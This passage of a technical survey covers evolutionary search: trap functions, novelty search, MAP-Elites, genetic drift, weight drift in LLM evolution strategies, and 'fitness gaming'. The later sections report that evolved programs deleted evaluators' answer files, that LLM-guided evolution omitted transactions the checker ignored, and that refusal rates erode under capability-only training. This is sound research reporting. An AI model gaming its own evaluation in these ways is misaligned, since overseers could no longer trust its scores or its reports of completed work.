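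Even then, nobody knows in advance which changes will help. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it used cheap models as well as strong ones, perhaps because the cheap models' worse suggestions were more varied. The weaker models would have had nothing to add if the strong ones could reliably foresee which changes would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise kept low-scoring agents because there was no way to tell which would have better descendants.

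The model also guides the search least well on problems that its training did little to prepare it for. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was good at combining standard ideas in ways mathematicians had not had time to try, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

These systems therefore provide little evidence that blind variation could produce general intelligence, since they start with a model that already contains much of the relevant knowledge. They are better evidence that evolutionary search can make an existing AI system more capable. How far this can go is unclear, because the fixed language model limits every agent built around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the scripts that train their own models, but did not attempt this because of the computation required.

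## Getting stuck: local optima, deception and lost diversity

A search that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent, because they scored below their parents. Evolutionary search can get stuck for several reasons, which call for different remedies. At a *local optimum*, no small change raises the score. Under *deception*, many changes raise the score but lead away from the best solution. In *premature convergence*, the members of a population become nearly identical before any is good.

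The 100-bit problem with a gap has local optima but little deception, since the search moves in the right direction and stops five bits short. The altered eight-bit problem, where 00000000 scores 9, is deceptive:

| Ones in the string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Bits that differ from the best string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

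Theorists call this a *trap function*. Every string except the best one, 00000000, scores its distance from 00000000, so every improvement moves the search further away unless it lands on 00000000 directly. Suppose the search flips one random bit at a time and accepts only improvements. From a string with two or more 1s, it can only add 1s. From a string with a single 1, all eight flips are improvements, but only one leads to 00000000. A search with a random start therefore finds the best string with probability 1/256 + 8/256 × 1/8, or 1 in 128, which is the same as the chance of finding it by drawing two different strings at random.

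*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses "deceptive" more broadly, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. That would include needle-in-a-haystack problems, where the scores give no direction. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it implies that ignoring the score can be better than following it.

### How quickly one lineage takes over

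Rudolph defines the *takeover time* as the expected number of rounds of selection before a population with one best member consists entirely of copies of that member. Goldberg and Deb calculate it for several selection methods in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. In *tournament selection*, the algorithm draws s members at random, copies the best of them into the next generation, and repeats this until the new generation has n members.

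A tournament fails to copy the best member only if all s draws miss it. If Q is the proportion of the population that are not copies of the best member, the next generation's proportion is therefore Q^s on average. Starting from one copy, the population has about one member left to replace after this many generations:

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

| Population | Tournaments of 2 | Tournaments of 4 | Tournaments of 10 |
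|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 generations | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 12 | 7 |

With tournaments of two, increasing the population from a thousand to a million delays takeover by only 11 generations. The calculation leaves out mutation and crossover, which keep real populations more varied.

Takeover does harm when the winning string has flaws. Goldberg and Deb explain that the wrong value of a bit with little effect on the score can spread because it happens to be in the same string as good values of bits with large effects. Once every member of the population has the wrong value, crossover cannot correct it, since neither parent has the right one. This can happen even on OneMax, which has no local optima and no deception. Mutation soon restores a single bit, but the wait grows exponentially with the number of bits that have to change together. Weaker selection gives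 the search more time to find the right values of such bits, but Goldberg and Deb think that selection weak enough to protect the bits with the smallest effects would probably be too slow to be practical.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley tested a search that ignores the goal. Simulated robots had to drive through a maze within a time limit. Each robot had sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned the sensor readings into movements. Evolution started with very simple networks and could add neurons and connections.

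The ordinary version scored each robot by how close it ended to the goal in a straight line. *Novelty search* instead scored how far it ended from the end points of other robots:

novelty of x = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over the k nearest neighbours μ_i

The neighbours came from the current population and an archive of robots that had been unusually novel when they first appeared. A third version scored robots at random. The versions otherwise used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

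| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness 56,334. On the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random, as one would expect under deception. (Lehman and Stanley give the number of successes for fitness as three in one place and four in another, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

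The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, while the real route leads away from it at first. A robot that stops in a dead end gets a high fitness score, and its descendants fill the population. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once several robots have ended there. Because walls enclose the maze, robots can then end somewhere new only by getting past more walls, so novelty search rewards the skill the task requires.

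Removing two outer walls broke this connection. Robots could now drive into the empty space outside and end somewhere new each time by leaving at a slightly different angle. Novelty search then did not do significantly better than fitness-based search.

The number of possible behaviours doesn't fully explain this. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as fast as before. They suggest that simple networks, which evolution tries first, can't produce many pointless paths. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) nevertheless warn that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. Both views can be right if the success of novelty search depends on how easily it can produce novelty without acquiring any useful skill. For general-purpose programs this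 is very easy, since a program can print a different number every time.

Novelty search also depends on what the researcher counts as a difference. Describing robots by their final positions built in the knowledge that position matters. When Lehman and Stanley described them only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 using final positions.

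A better fitness function could also have removed the deception, for example by measuring the remaining distance along the route instead of in a straight line, but someone would have to know the route. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective, the less informative its scores. This seems plausible for problems nobody has solved, though OneMax shows that a long search can still have a perfectly informative score.

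### Keeping different candidates alive

MAP-Elites still selects candidates by score, but they compete only within their own cell of a grid. The user chooses the features that define the cells, such as a robot's height and weight. In each step, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random and mutates a copy of its candidate. It then scores the child, measures its features, and stores it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

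On the trap function, the feature could be the number of ones, which gives nine cells. If the search starts from 11111111, flipping one bit produces a string with seven ones. This string scores lower than its parent but survives because its cell is empty. If every step flips exactly one bit, the search reaches 00000000 after about 132 steps on average, compared with 16.8 million for the (1+1) algorithm. With an unsuitable feature, such as the value of the first bit, the search would get stuck again because the two cells would fill with 11111111 and 01111111.

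Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for score. Neural networks had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The features for MAP-Elites were a network's connection cost and its modularity, or how far it divides into separate parts. The best networks from MAP-Elites scored significantly higher than those from the score-only algorithm (p < 10^−7) over 20 runs of each, with equal numbers of evaluations. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary and suggest that the task is deceptive.

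*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) analyses two classes of hard problems. One is set cover, where the aim is to choose sets that together contain every required item at the lowest total cost. The paper proves that MAP-Elites finds solutions about as close to the optimum as any polynomial-time method can guarantee, while a standard population that selects only for score needs exponential time on some instances. Like the trap function, this result shows that diversity can help enormously on some problems, but it doesn't show that diversity usually helps that much.

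The drawback is that this takes a large number of evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The grid in the network experiment had 512 × 512 cells, so filling it would take at least 262,144 evaluations. A grid with ten features and ten values for each would have 10 billion cells.

Island populations can preserve diversity without using features. Each island converges quickly, but different islands may converge on different strings, and occasional exchange between them lets crossover combine their strengths. Goldberg and Deb warn that this isn't a general solution, because crossover may be unable to cut and join the right pieces. Very frequent exchange makes the islands act as one population, which a single lineage can take over.

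Running separate populations can raise the chance of success even if they never exchange individuals. In the maze experiments, fitness-based search solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, so 20 separate populations with the same success rate would have a 79% chance of at least one success. Together they might use up to 5 million evaluations, whereas novelty search needed about 35,000 on average when it succeeded.

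### Picbreeder and its stepping stones

The idea for novelty search came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose the images they liked, and the software mutated and crossed the mathematical functions that drew them. Anyone could continue from an image someone else had published. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) reports over 10,000 published images and emphasizes that the site had no overall goal. According to Lehman and colleagues, Kenneth Stanley, who helped create the site, was breeding images from an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make.

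In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same algorithm could find Picbreeder images again if the fitness function rewarded resemblance to them. They ran 20 searches for each of six images.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
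| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The line of descent that led to the Skull involved about 1,100 images, at 15 per generation, while each automated search could score 4.5 million. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so selecting for resemblance to a skull would not have favored them. Woolley and Stanley conclude that the *stepping stones* to a good design seldom resemble it, and that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search worse.

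But Woolley and Stanley chose their targets in hindsight. Any particular image among 10,000 may be hard to find again, just as any particular hand of cards is unlikely. They acknowledge that even people would find it virtually impossible to evolve the Skull again from scratch. They reply that Picbreeder's real result is a steady supply of interesting images, of which the Skull is only one. That is a good reply if any interesting result will do, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a particular one. Nobody knows how many different designs would be intelligent or how easily a search could reach them, so we can't say which of these cases is closer to evolving general AI.

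Another objection is that people made the selections in Picbreeder. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the vast majority of images in the site's search space are meaningless blobs, and credits its success to human guidance combined with the way it encodes images. Users could recognise a promising symmetry or the beginnings of a face, so a search without an explicit objective can still draw on a great deal of human knowledge.

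Mouret and Clune's experiment avoids both objections, since no person chose the parents. They traced the ancestry of four randomly selected networks and found that the lineages often passed through many different regions of the grid. Most children were similar to their parents, but the differences added up over many generations. Four lineages on one task are weak evidence for a general rule, and OneMax is a counterexample, because every better string there resembles the best one more closely. The stepping-stone claim therefore applies to some landscapes, which may include those of many ambitious problems.

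### When candidates compete with each other

In *coevolution*, candidates earn their scores against other evolving candidates, for example by playing games. Researchers hope for an arms race in which each side's progress gives the other a new problem to solve. Lehman and Stanley list three common failures: the two sides settle at a mediocre level, cycle through the same strategies, or become so unevenly matched that scores no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

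Cycles occur in games like rock-paper-scissors. If the current champion plays rock, selection favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new champion beats the previous one, so a chart of wins against the latest opponent shows perfect success, even though the third new champion plays exactly as the original did.

If one side becomes so much stronger than the other that it wins every game, all its candidates score 1 and all the losing side's candidates score 0. Selection can then no longer tell better candidates from worse ones on either side, even if some of the losers came much closer to winning than others.

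*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects in Core War, a game in which programs called *warriors* share a computer's memory and win by making their opponents crash. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated the warriors, and MAP-Elites kept them varied. Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human ones. But a single evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9% on average, so success against the opponent used in the search was weak evidence of general strength.

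They then ran searches over many rounds. In each round, a new warrior had to beat earlier champions, which no longer changed. When the search used only the latest champion, the results contained many cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Using up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The drawback of a longer history is that each battle includes more opponents, so the newest one has less influence on the score. Replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell made the search significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

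Warriors from later rounds also beat or tied with more of the 317 human-written warriors in a test set, even when the search had used only the latest champion as an opponent. Cycling and progress can therefore occur together, and wins against the latest champion aren't enough to distinguish them. Because the old champions stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't show how often, when both sides keep adapting, one would get so far ahead that their contests no longer guided selection.

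Kumar and colleagues could measure real progress because they had decades of human-written warriors to test against. If evolved programs surpassed all of those, measuring further progress would require another outside test, such as problems whose answers people can check.

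## Drift: change that selection does not control

A population can change completely without selection. *Drift* here means change by chance, in a population or in the weights of a neural network. In drift analysis, the word refers to expected progress instead. Drift matters most for traits that the fitness function doesn't score, because selection doesn't restore them after chance alters them.

### Chance in a finite population

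The Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift, keeps a population at N members. Each member of the next generation copies one member of the present generation, drawn at random. In a population of ten, each member has a (9/10)^10, or about 35%, chance of leaving no copies. Lost lineages never return, so eventually the whole population descends from a single member of today's population.

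If all N members are equally fit, each has a 1/N chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population. A new mutation that has no effect therefore has a 1/N chance of *fixation*, or spreading to the whole population. Variation disappears along the way, and a population of 100 loses half of it in about 69 generations. A population can therefore converge even when every candidate has the same score.

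To add selection, the model draws fitter members more often. The canonical genetic algorithm chooses parents in exactly this way. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the chance of fixation. For a single mutant in a population with one copy of each gene, it is approximately:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the mutant's relative advantage, so s = 0.01 means 1% more copies on average. Suppose a canonical genetic algorithm is working on OneMax with 100 bits, and every string has 90 ones. A mutant with 91 ones has an advantage of 1/90, or 1.1%, and a mutant with 89 has a disadvantage of the same size. If we leave out crossover and let one mutation spread or vanish before the next appears, the chances of fixation are:

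| Mutation | Population of 50 | Population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a one | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Has no effect | 2% | 0.1% |
| Removes a one | 1.1% | 5 in a trillion |

The large and small populations both lose about 97 or 98% of useful mutations, mostly within a few generations, because each mutation starts as a single copy. Harmful mutations practically never spread to the whole of the large population, but in the small one they are a third as likely to do so as useful ones.

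When a string has 90 ones, mutation also changes a one nine times as often as a zero. In the small population, harmful mutations therefore spread through the whole population three times as often as useful ones, and the strings get worse until the two kinds spread equally often, at about 78 ones. The population moves away from the fitness function's single peak even though the function is perfectly accurate.

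As a rule, selection does not control a mutation whose advantage or disadvantage is small compared with 1/N, where N is the population size. Biologists call such mutations *effectively neutral*. In a population of 50, these are mutations with effects well below 2%.

Engineers can largely avoid this kind of drift if their scores are exact. The (1+1) algorithm rejects any new candidate that scores lower than the current one, so it drifts only among candidates with equal scores. In a tournament, the candidate with the higher score wins, however small the difference.

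Noisy scores bring the problem back. Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of all tasks and its child would solve 51%. The evaluator tests each on a separate random sample of 100 tasks, and the search accepts the child if it scores at least as well as its parent. The search then accepts this child about 58% of the time, but it also accepts a child that would solve only 49% of all tasks in about 47% of cases. If harmful changes of this size are 25% more common than useful ones, most of the changes it accepts are harmful. Distinguishing 50% from 51% with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 tasks per agent. Saving the highest-scoring agent so far does not fix this, because its score may be due to luck.

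### The error threshold

Mutation can also overwhelm selection in an unlimited population, where chance has no influence on the outcome. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen analysed a best sequence of L letters that makes A times as many copies as any other sequence. If each letter has a probability u of being wrong in the copy, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. Leaving aside the rare mutations that recreate the best sequence, it persists only if:

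A × (1 − u)^L > 1

Suppose the best sequence makes ten times as many copies as each of the others, and 1% of letters are copied wrongly. If the sequence has 100 letters, it eventually makes up about 30% of the population. With 200 letters its share is about 4%, and with 230 it disappears, although selection favours it as strongly as before.

Selection can maintain sequences of up to roughly (ln A)/u letters, where A is the sequence's advantage and u is the error rate per letter. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows sequences ten times as long, whereas raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the length. This creates a puzzle about the origin of life, because accurate copying needs enzymes, and enzymes need long genes.

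At the usual flip probability of 1/n per bit, about 37% of copies are perfect, so the best string needs about 2.7 times as many copies as an average string to persist. The canonical genetic algorithm gives a string of 100 ones only about twice as many copies as a random string, which is too few. An engineer can solve this by saving the best string separately.

The threshold is this sharp only when one sequence scores best and all the others score equally poorly. On a smoother landscape such as OneMax, a higher mutation rate lowers the average score gradually.

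### Bloat: programs that grow without improving

In genetic programming, programs tend to keep growing while their scores hardly improve. Much of the added code does nothing, such as a branch that adds x − x to a result. Researchers call this growth *bloat* and have several explanations for it. It makes programs slower to run and harder to read.

Useless code may protect a program from crossover. If a program has 20 working instructions and 180 useless ones, a random cut falls in the useless part 90% of the time, and the child works as well as its parent. Programs padded with useless code then leave more working descendants, although the fitness function never rewards the padding.

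William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1997 that long programs are more numerous than short ones. A program built from three two-input operations can have 5 tree shapes, while one built from ten can have 16,796. A search that moves among equally good programs therefore tends to find longer ones.

A later explanation starts with crossover, which spreads out program sizes. Two parents with 10 instructions each might swap branches and produce children with 4 and 16. If the task needs at least 8 instructions, the smaller child fails and the larger one survives, so the average size rises.

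Chance alone can't explain bloat when crossover swaps branches, because a swap leaves the total size of the two programs unchanged. Selection must therefore remove more short programs than long ones. The three explanations are compatible with this and with each other, and their importance probably depends on the variation operator. Bloat is more a side effect of selection than drift in the strict sense, though it resembles drift because it affects a property the fitness function leaves out. The usual remedy is to subtract a little from the score for each instruction, but if the penalty is too high, selection favors tiny programs that barely work.

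### When neutral change helps

Drift can also take a search to places that selection alone wouldn't reach. Suppose an improvement requires changing two particular bits out of 100, and neither change has any effect alone. A search that flips one random bit per step and accepts ties makes both changes after 200 steps on average. A search that rejects ties has to flip both bits at once, which takes 10,000 steps on average if each bit flips with probability 1/100.

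Biology has many such paths. Different RNA sequences often fold into the same shape, so a sequence can change letter by letter without losing its function. After enough neutral changes, it may be one mutation away from a useful shape that its ancestor couldn't have reached. When an organism has a spare copy of a gene, the spare can change in the same way while the original keeps working. A small population can even cross a shallow valley, because slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread.

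But neutral change has no direction. If the improvement needs 20 particular bits instead of two, with no reward for the first 19, the search that accepts ties takes more than five million steps on average. Neutral paths are therefore most useful when they are short and connect improvements that the fitness function rewards.

### Random walks in the weights of language models

Evolution strategies make a neural network's weights drift, because most of each update is random movement that barely affects the score but stays in the weights. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) worked out how far this drift moves the weights.

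If the scores contain no information about a weight, averaging the noise of N copies changes that weight by a random amount with variance α²/N, where α is the learning rate. Changes from different steps are independent, so their variances add. For d weights and T steps, the expected squared distance from the starting point is:

α² × d × T / N

Hoy and colleagues tuned a model with 4 billion weights on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the earlier experiments. They used a learning rate of 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 steps. The formula gives a squared distance of 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. GRPO, the gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, moved the same model by only 1.00 and reached almost the same accuracy, 74.5% compared with 75.1%.

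The formula assumes that no weight matters for the task, and it has no fitted parameters. Over 500 steps, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction, both in this model and in a second one with 3.2 billion weights. Almost all the movement was therefore a random walk. The part of the movement through which the model learned the task was too small to show up clearly in the total distance.

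A distance of 87 amounts to only about 0.0014 per weight, close to the 0.0015 per weight of noise that separated each copy from its parent in a single step. After 100 steps, the model was thus about as far from its starting point as a copy is from its parent, which helps explain why it still worked.

This kind of drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, while steady progress along the gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the squared drift for about the same progress. Doubling the population has the same effect, and either change doubles the number of copies to score. *Hyper-ES* instead restricts the directions in which the weights can move. For a model with half a billion weights, it evolves only 960 numbers, which determine how to combine the changes from ten short reinforcement-learning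 runs. This limits drift, but those runs require gradients.

### What the drift does to other abilities

To see whether drift damages what a model already knows, Hoy and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in a row, with 100 steps of evolution strategies for each. They also tested it on two benchmarks not used in training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8%. Training with GRPO instead raised it slightly, to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, evolution strategies raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%.

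The number of steps made a large difference to the four training tasks. With 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model did better on each task when trained on it alone, but in the sequence it lost much of what it had learned earlier. Hoy and colleagues describe the results with 100 steps as comparatively stable. That description fits most tasks but is less accurate for Countdown, where accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, on average over three runs that varied widely. In a single sequence with the second model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while GRPO's rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. The decline in MMLU also occurred with 100 steps, so using fewer steps reduces forgetting but does not prevent it.

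Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that a model can forget while training on a single task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. One would expect this from drift, since the random walk continues after the useful signal has run out. After 500 steps, the weights had moved about a thousand times as far as with GRPO.

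Abdi and colleagues' evidence comes from one model, one training task and one test of older abilities. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, studied four models and argue that large weight changes don't have to cause forgetting. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet the models largely kept their scores on tasks outside the training. Accuracy on the training task also stayed broadly the same after the researchers undid the smaller weight changes, which made up 78 to 93% of all changed weights. They attribute the forgetting found earlier to overfitting on a small training set.

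The best support for their view comes from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. After it was trained on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy on those problems rose from 77.7% to 81.6%, and its average on five other tasks rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The result for the largest model, with 7 billion weights, doesn't show that a model can learn a new skill this way without losing old ones, because its accuracy with one attempt per problem fell slightly even on the mathematics it was trained on, from 91.8% to 91.0%.

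Overfitting may well contribute, since Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 training examples per task. But the random walk doesn't depend on the examples, and another of their experiments suggests that it can do harm by itself. They moved the weights of a trained model further and further in a random direction, and separately in the direction that evolution strategies had taken. MMLU and IFEval scores declined similarly in both cases. Moving the same distance in GRPO's direction did more damage, so distance alone is a poor measure of harm when comparing methods.

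The results in all three papers suggest that a pretrained model tolerates random movement up to some distance, which depends on the model and the ability being tested. Drift makes forgetting more likely the longer training continues, but only testing each ability can show whether it has survived.

### What the score leaves out

Selection doesn't maintain a property that has no effect on the score. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but the ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans lost this ability, probably because their food supplied enough vitamin C that the broken gene did no harm. Some unscored properties survive because a scored one depends on them. A language model evolved on arithmetic puzzles still has to read the question, so selection protects some of its knowledge of language. The puzzles don't require knowledge of history, so the model can lose it without lowering its score.

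The same applies to safety. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a model doesn't need this habit to solve arithmetic puzzles. The three studies of weight drift tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not refusals, so they don't show how quickly evolution strategies would weaken them. Related evidence comes from models that train themselves on problems they generate. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, ran two such methods on three models, rewarding only capability. The models refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70 to 75% after 500 steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined after self-training in every model tested, and that one agent stopped avoiding phishing websites.

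Liu and colleagues used gradient-based training, which can damage an unscored property systematically, so these results don't come from random drift, despite the word "evolve" in both titles. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights in directions that don't affect safety, but that the curvature of the landscape then bends the path towards directions that do. Evolution strategies follow a noisy version of the same gradient, so they could cause this kind of damage in addition to drift. Replacing evolution with gradient descent would remove most of the random drift but wouldn't protect the unscored property.

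Protecting a property from drift requires an additional constraint or a score that measures the property. Liu and colleagues identified a set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that cause a model to refuse, and penalised changes to them during training. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of capability. This method only works for properties that someone has thought of and can locate inside the model.

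A safety test that forms part of the score also needs enough weight to affect which copies are selected. Suppose task accuracy on 200 questions makes up 99% of a 100-point score and the refusal rate on harmful requests makes up 1%. A copy that refuses 25 percentage points fewer harmful requests then loses only 0.25 points, while one more correct answer adds almost 0.5. Selection would favor that copy over one that refuses more if it answered just one more question correctly.

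## Fitness gaming: high scores that defeat the purpose

A property that the score doesn't measure may survive for a while by chance, but selection removes it quickly if losing it raises the score. *Fitness gaming*, in which a candidate gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, often arises this way. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps any variant that happens to score well.

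Suppose an engineer wants a robot that walks, and scores each design by how far it travels in ten seconds. A tall robot that topples forward covers some distance without walking, so the fitness function rewards the wrong thing. Another robot travels far because the simulator miscalculates friction, which is a bug in the evaluator. A third is an ordinary walker that scored well because it had the wind behind it during its only test.

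Repeating the test exposes the lucky robot, since the wind will probably be different. Exposing the robot that depends on the friction bug takes a real-world test. The toppling robot passes both tests because it does travel that far, so someone has to notice that it isn't walking. Luck isn't gaming in the strict sense, since nothing in the lucky robot's design produces its high score. But a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores will often pick a lucky candidate, which disappoints the engineer in much the same way.

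### Classical cases

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, and the neural networks that moved their joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. The simulator measured their speed correctly, so the fault was in the fitness function. Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to settle before he rewarded movement.

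Correcting a fitness measure once isn't always enough. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures for jumping and scored the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, which a motionless tower can't raise. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high as before, again without jumping. They were a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The pole's foot kicked off the ground, the creature fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air.

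GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers tested it on a faulty sorting program, they checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files, and with nothing left to compare, the evaluator gave every program full marks. When a fitness function limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

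In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

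These cases show that fitness gaming happens in many kinds of search, but a selection of anecdotes can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected, though this is an impression based on experience rather than a measurement.

### What the best of 1,000 noisy scores is worth

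Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates once each. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test adds independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

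The winner's true quality is lower, and its average value follows from the two variances:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Here the variances are equal, so the expected quality is half the score, or about 2.3. The best candidate among the 1,000 has a quality of about 3.2, but the search usually doesn't select it. Testing every candidate ten times and averaging the results cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth. The winner then scores about 3.4 and has a true quality of about 3.1, but the search requires ten times as many tests.

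A larger search still helps in this model. With a million candidates, the best score averages about 6.9 and the winner's true quality about 3.4. But the exaggeration also grows, from 2.3 to 3.4. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Oved and colleagues cite it to explain why the best score from several noisy runs rises with the number of runs.

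Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem in searches for *agent scaffolds*, programs that make a series of calls to a language model and combine the answers. The scaffolds solved problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers searched with two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and with independent sampling. From each search, they kept the scaffold that did best on the 2024 problems over three rounds of testing. On the 2025 problems, the accuracy of all three scaffolds fell by more than 10%. All three also did worse than a majority vote, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer is used.

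The 2025 problems were probably harder, since majority voting also lost about 5%. But when Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same 2024 problems, the scaffolds scored lower than before, so part of the original advantage was luck. These tests also removed the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of independent sampling's.

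The noise in measured accuracy is large enough to inflate the top score. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the accuracy to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, the standard deviation would therefore be about 2.2 points. If 50 equally good scaffolds each had this much noise, the best of them would score about 5 points above its true accuracy.

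To save compute, Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing all scaffolds briefly and then retesting the top 20%. They estimate that this takes half as much compute as testing every scaffold 60 times. With this method and a stricter rule for comparing the retested scaffolds, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Exploits in LLM-guided evolution

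Research on LLM-guided program evolution now includes rough counts of exploits as well as anecdotes. In one task, a program puts database transactions in an order that lets the whole batch finish as early as possible. Oved and colleagues used three workloads of 100 transactions each, with this score:

1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

The evaluator checked that a schedule put its transactions in a valid order, but not that it included every transaction in the workload. The best complete schedule took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. The search strategy AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. Its schedule took 46 units and scored 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload, but this was harder to spot because it scored 4,973, only 13% above the best complete schedule.

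In their later paper on token costs, Oved and colleagues ran the programs again and counted only those that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's best score fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. The third strategy, EvoX, stayed at 1.04 because its winning programs had placed every transaction, so it moved from last of the three to slightly ahead.

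Oved and colleagues also checked the best program from each run on all five of their tasks:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
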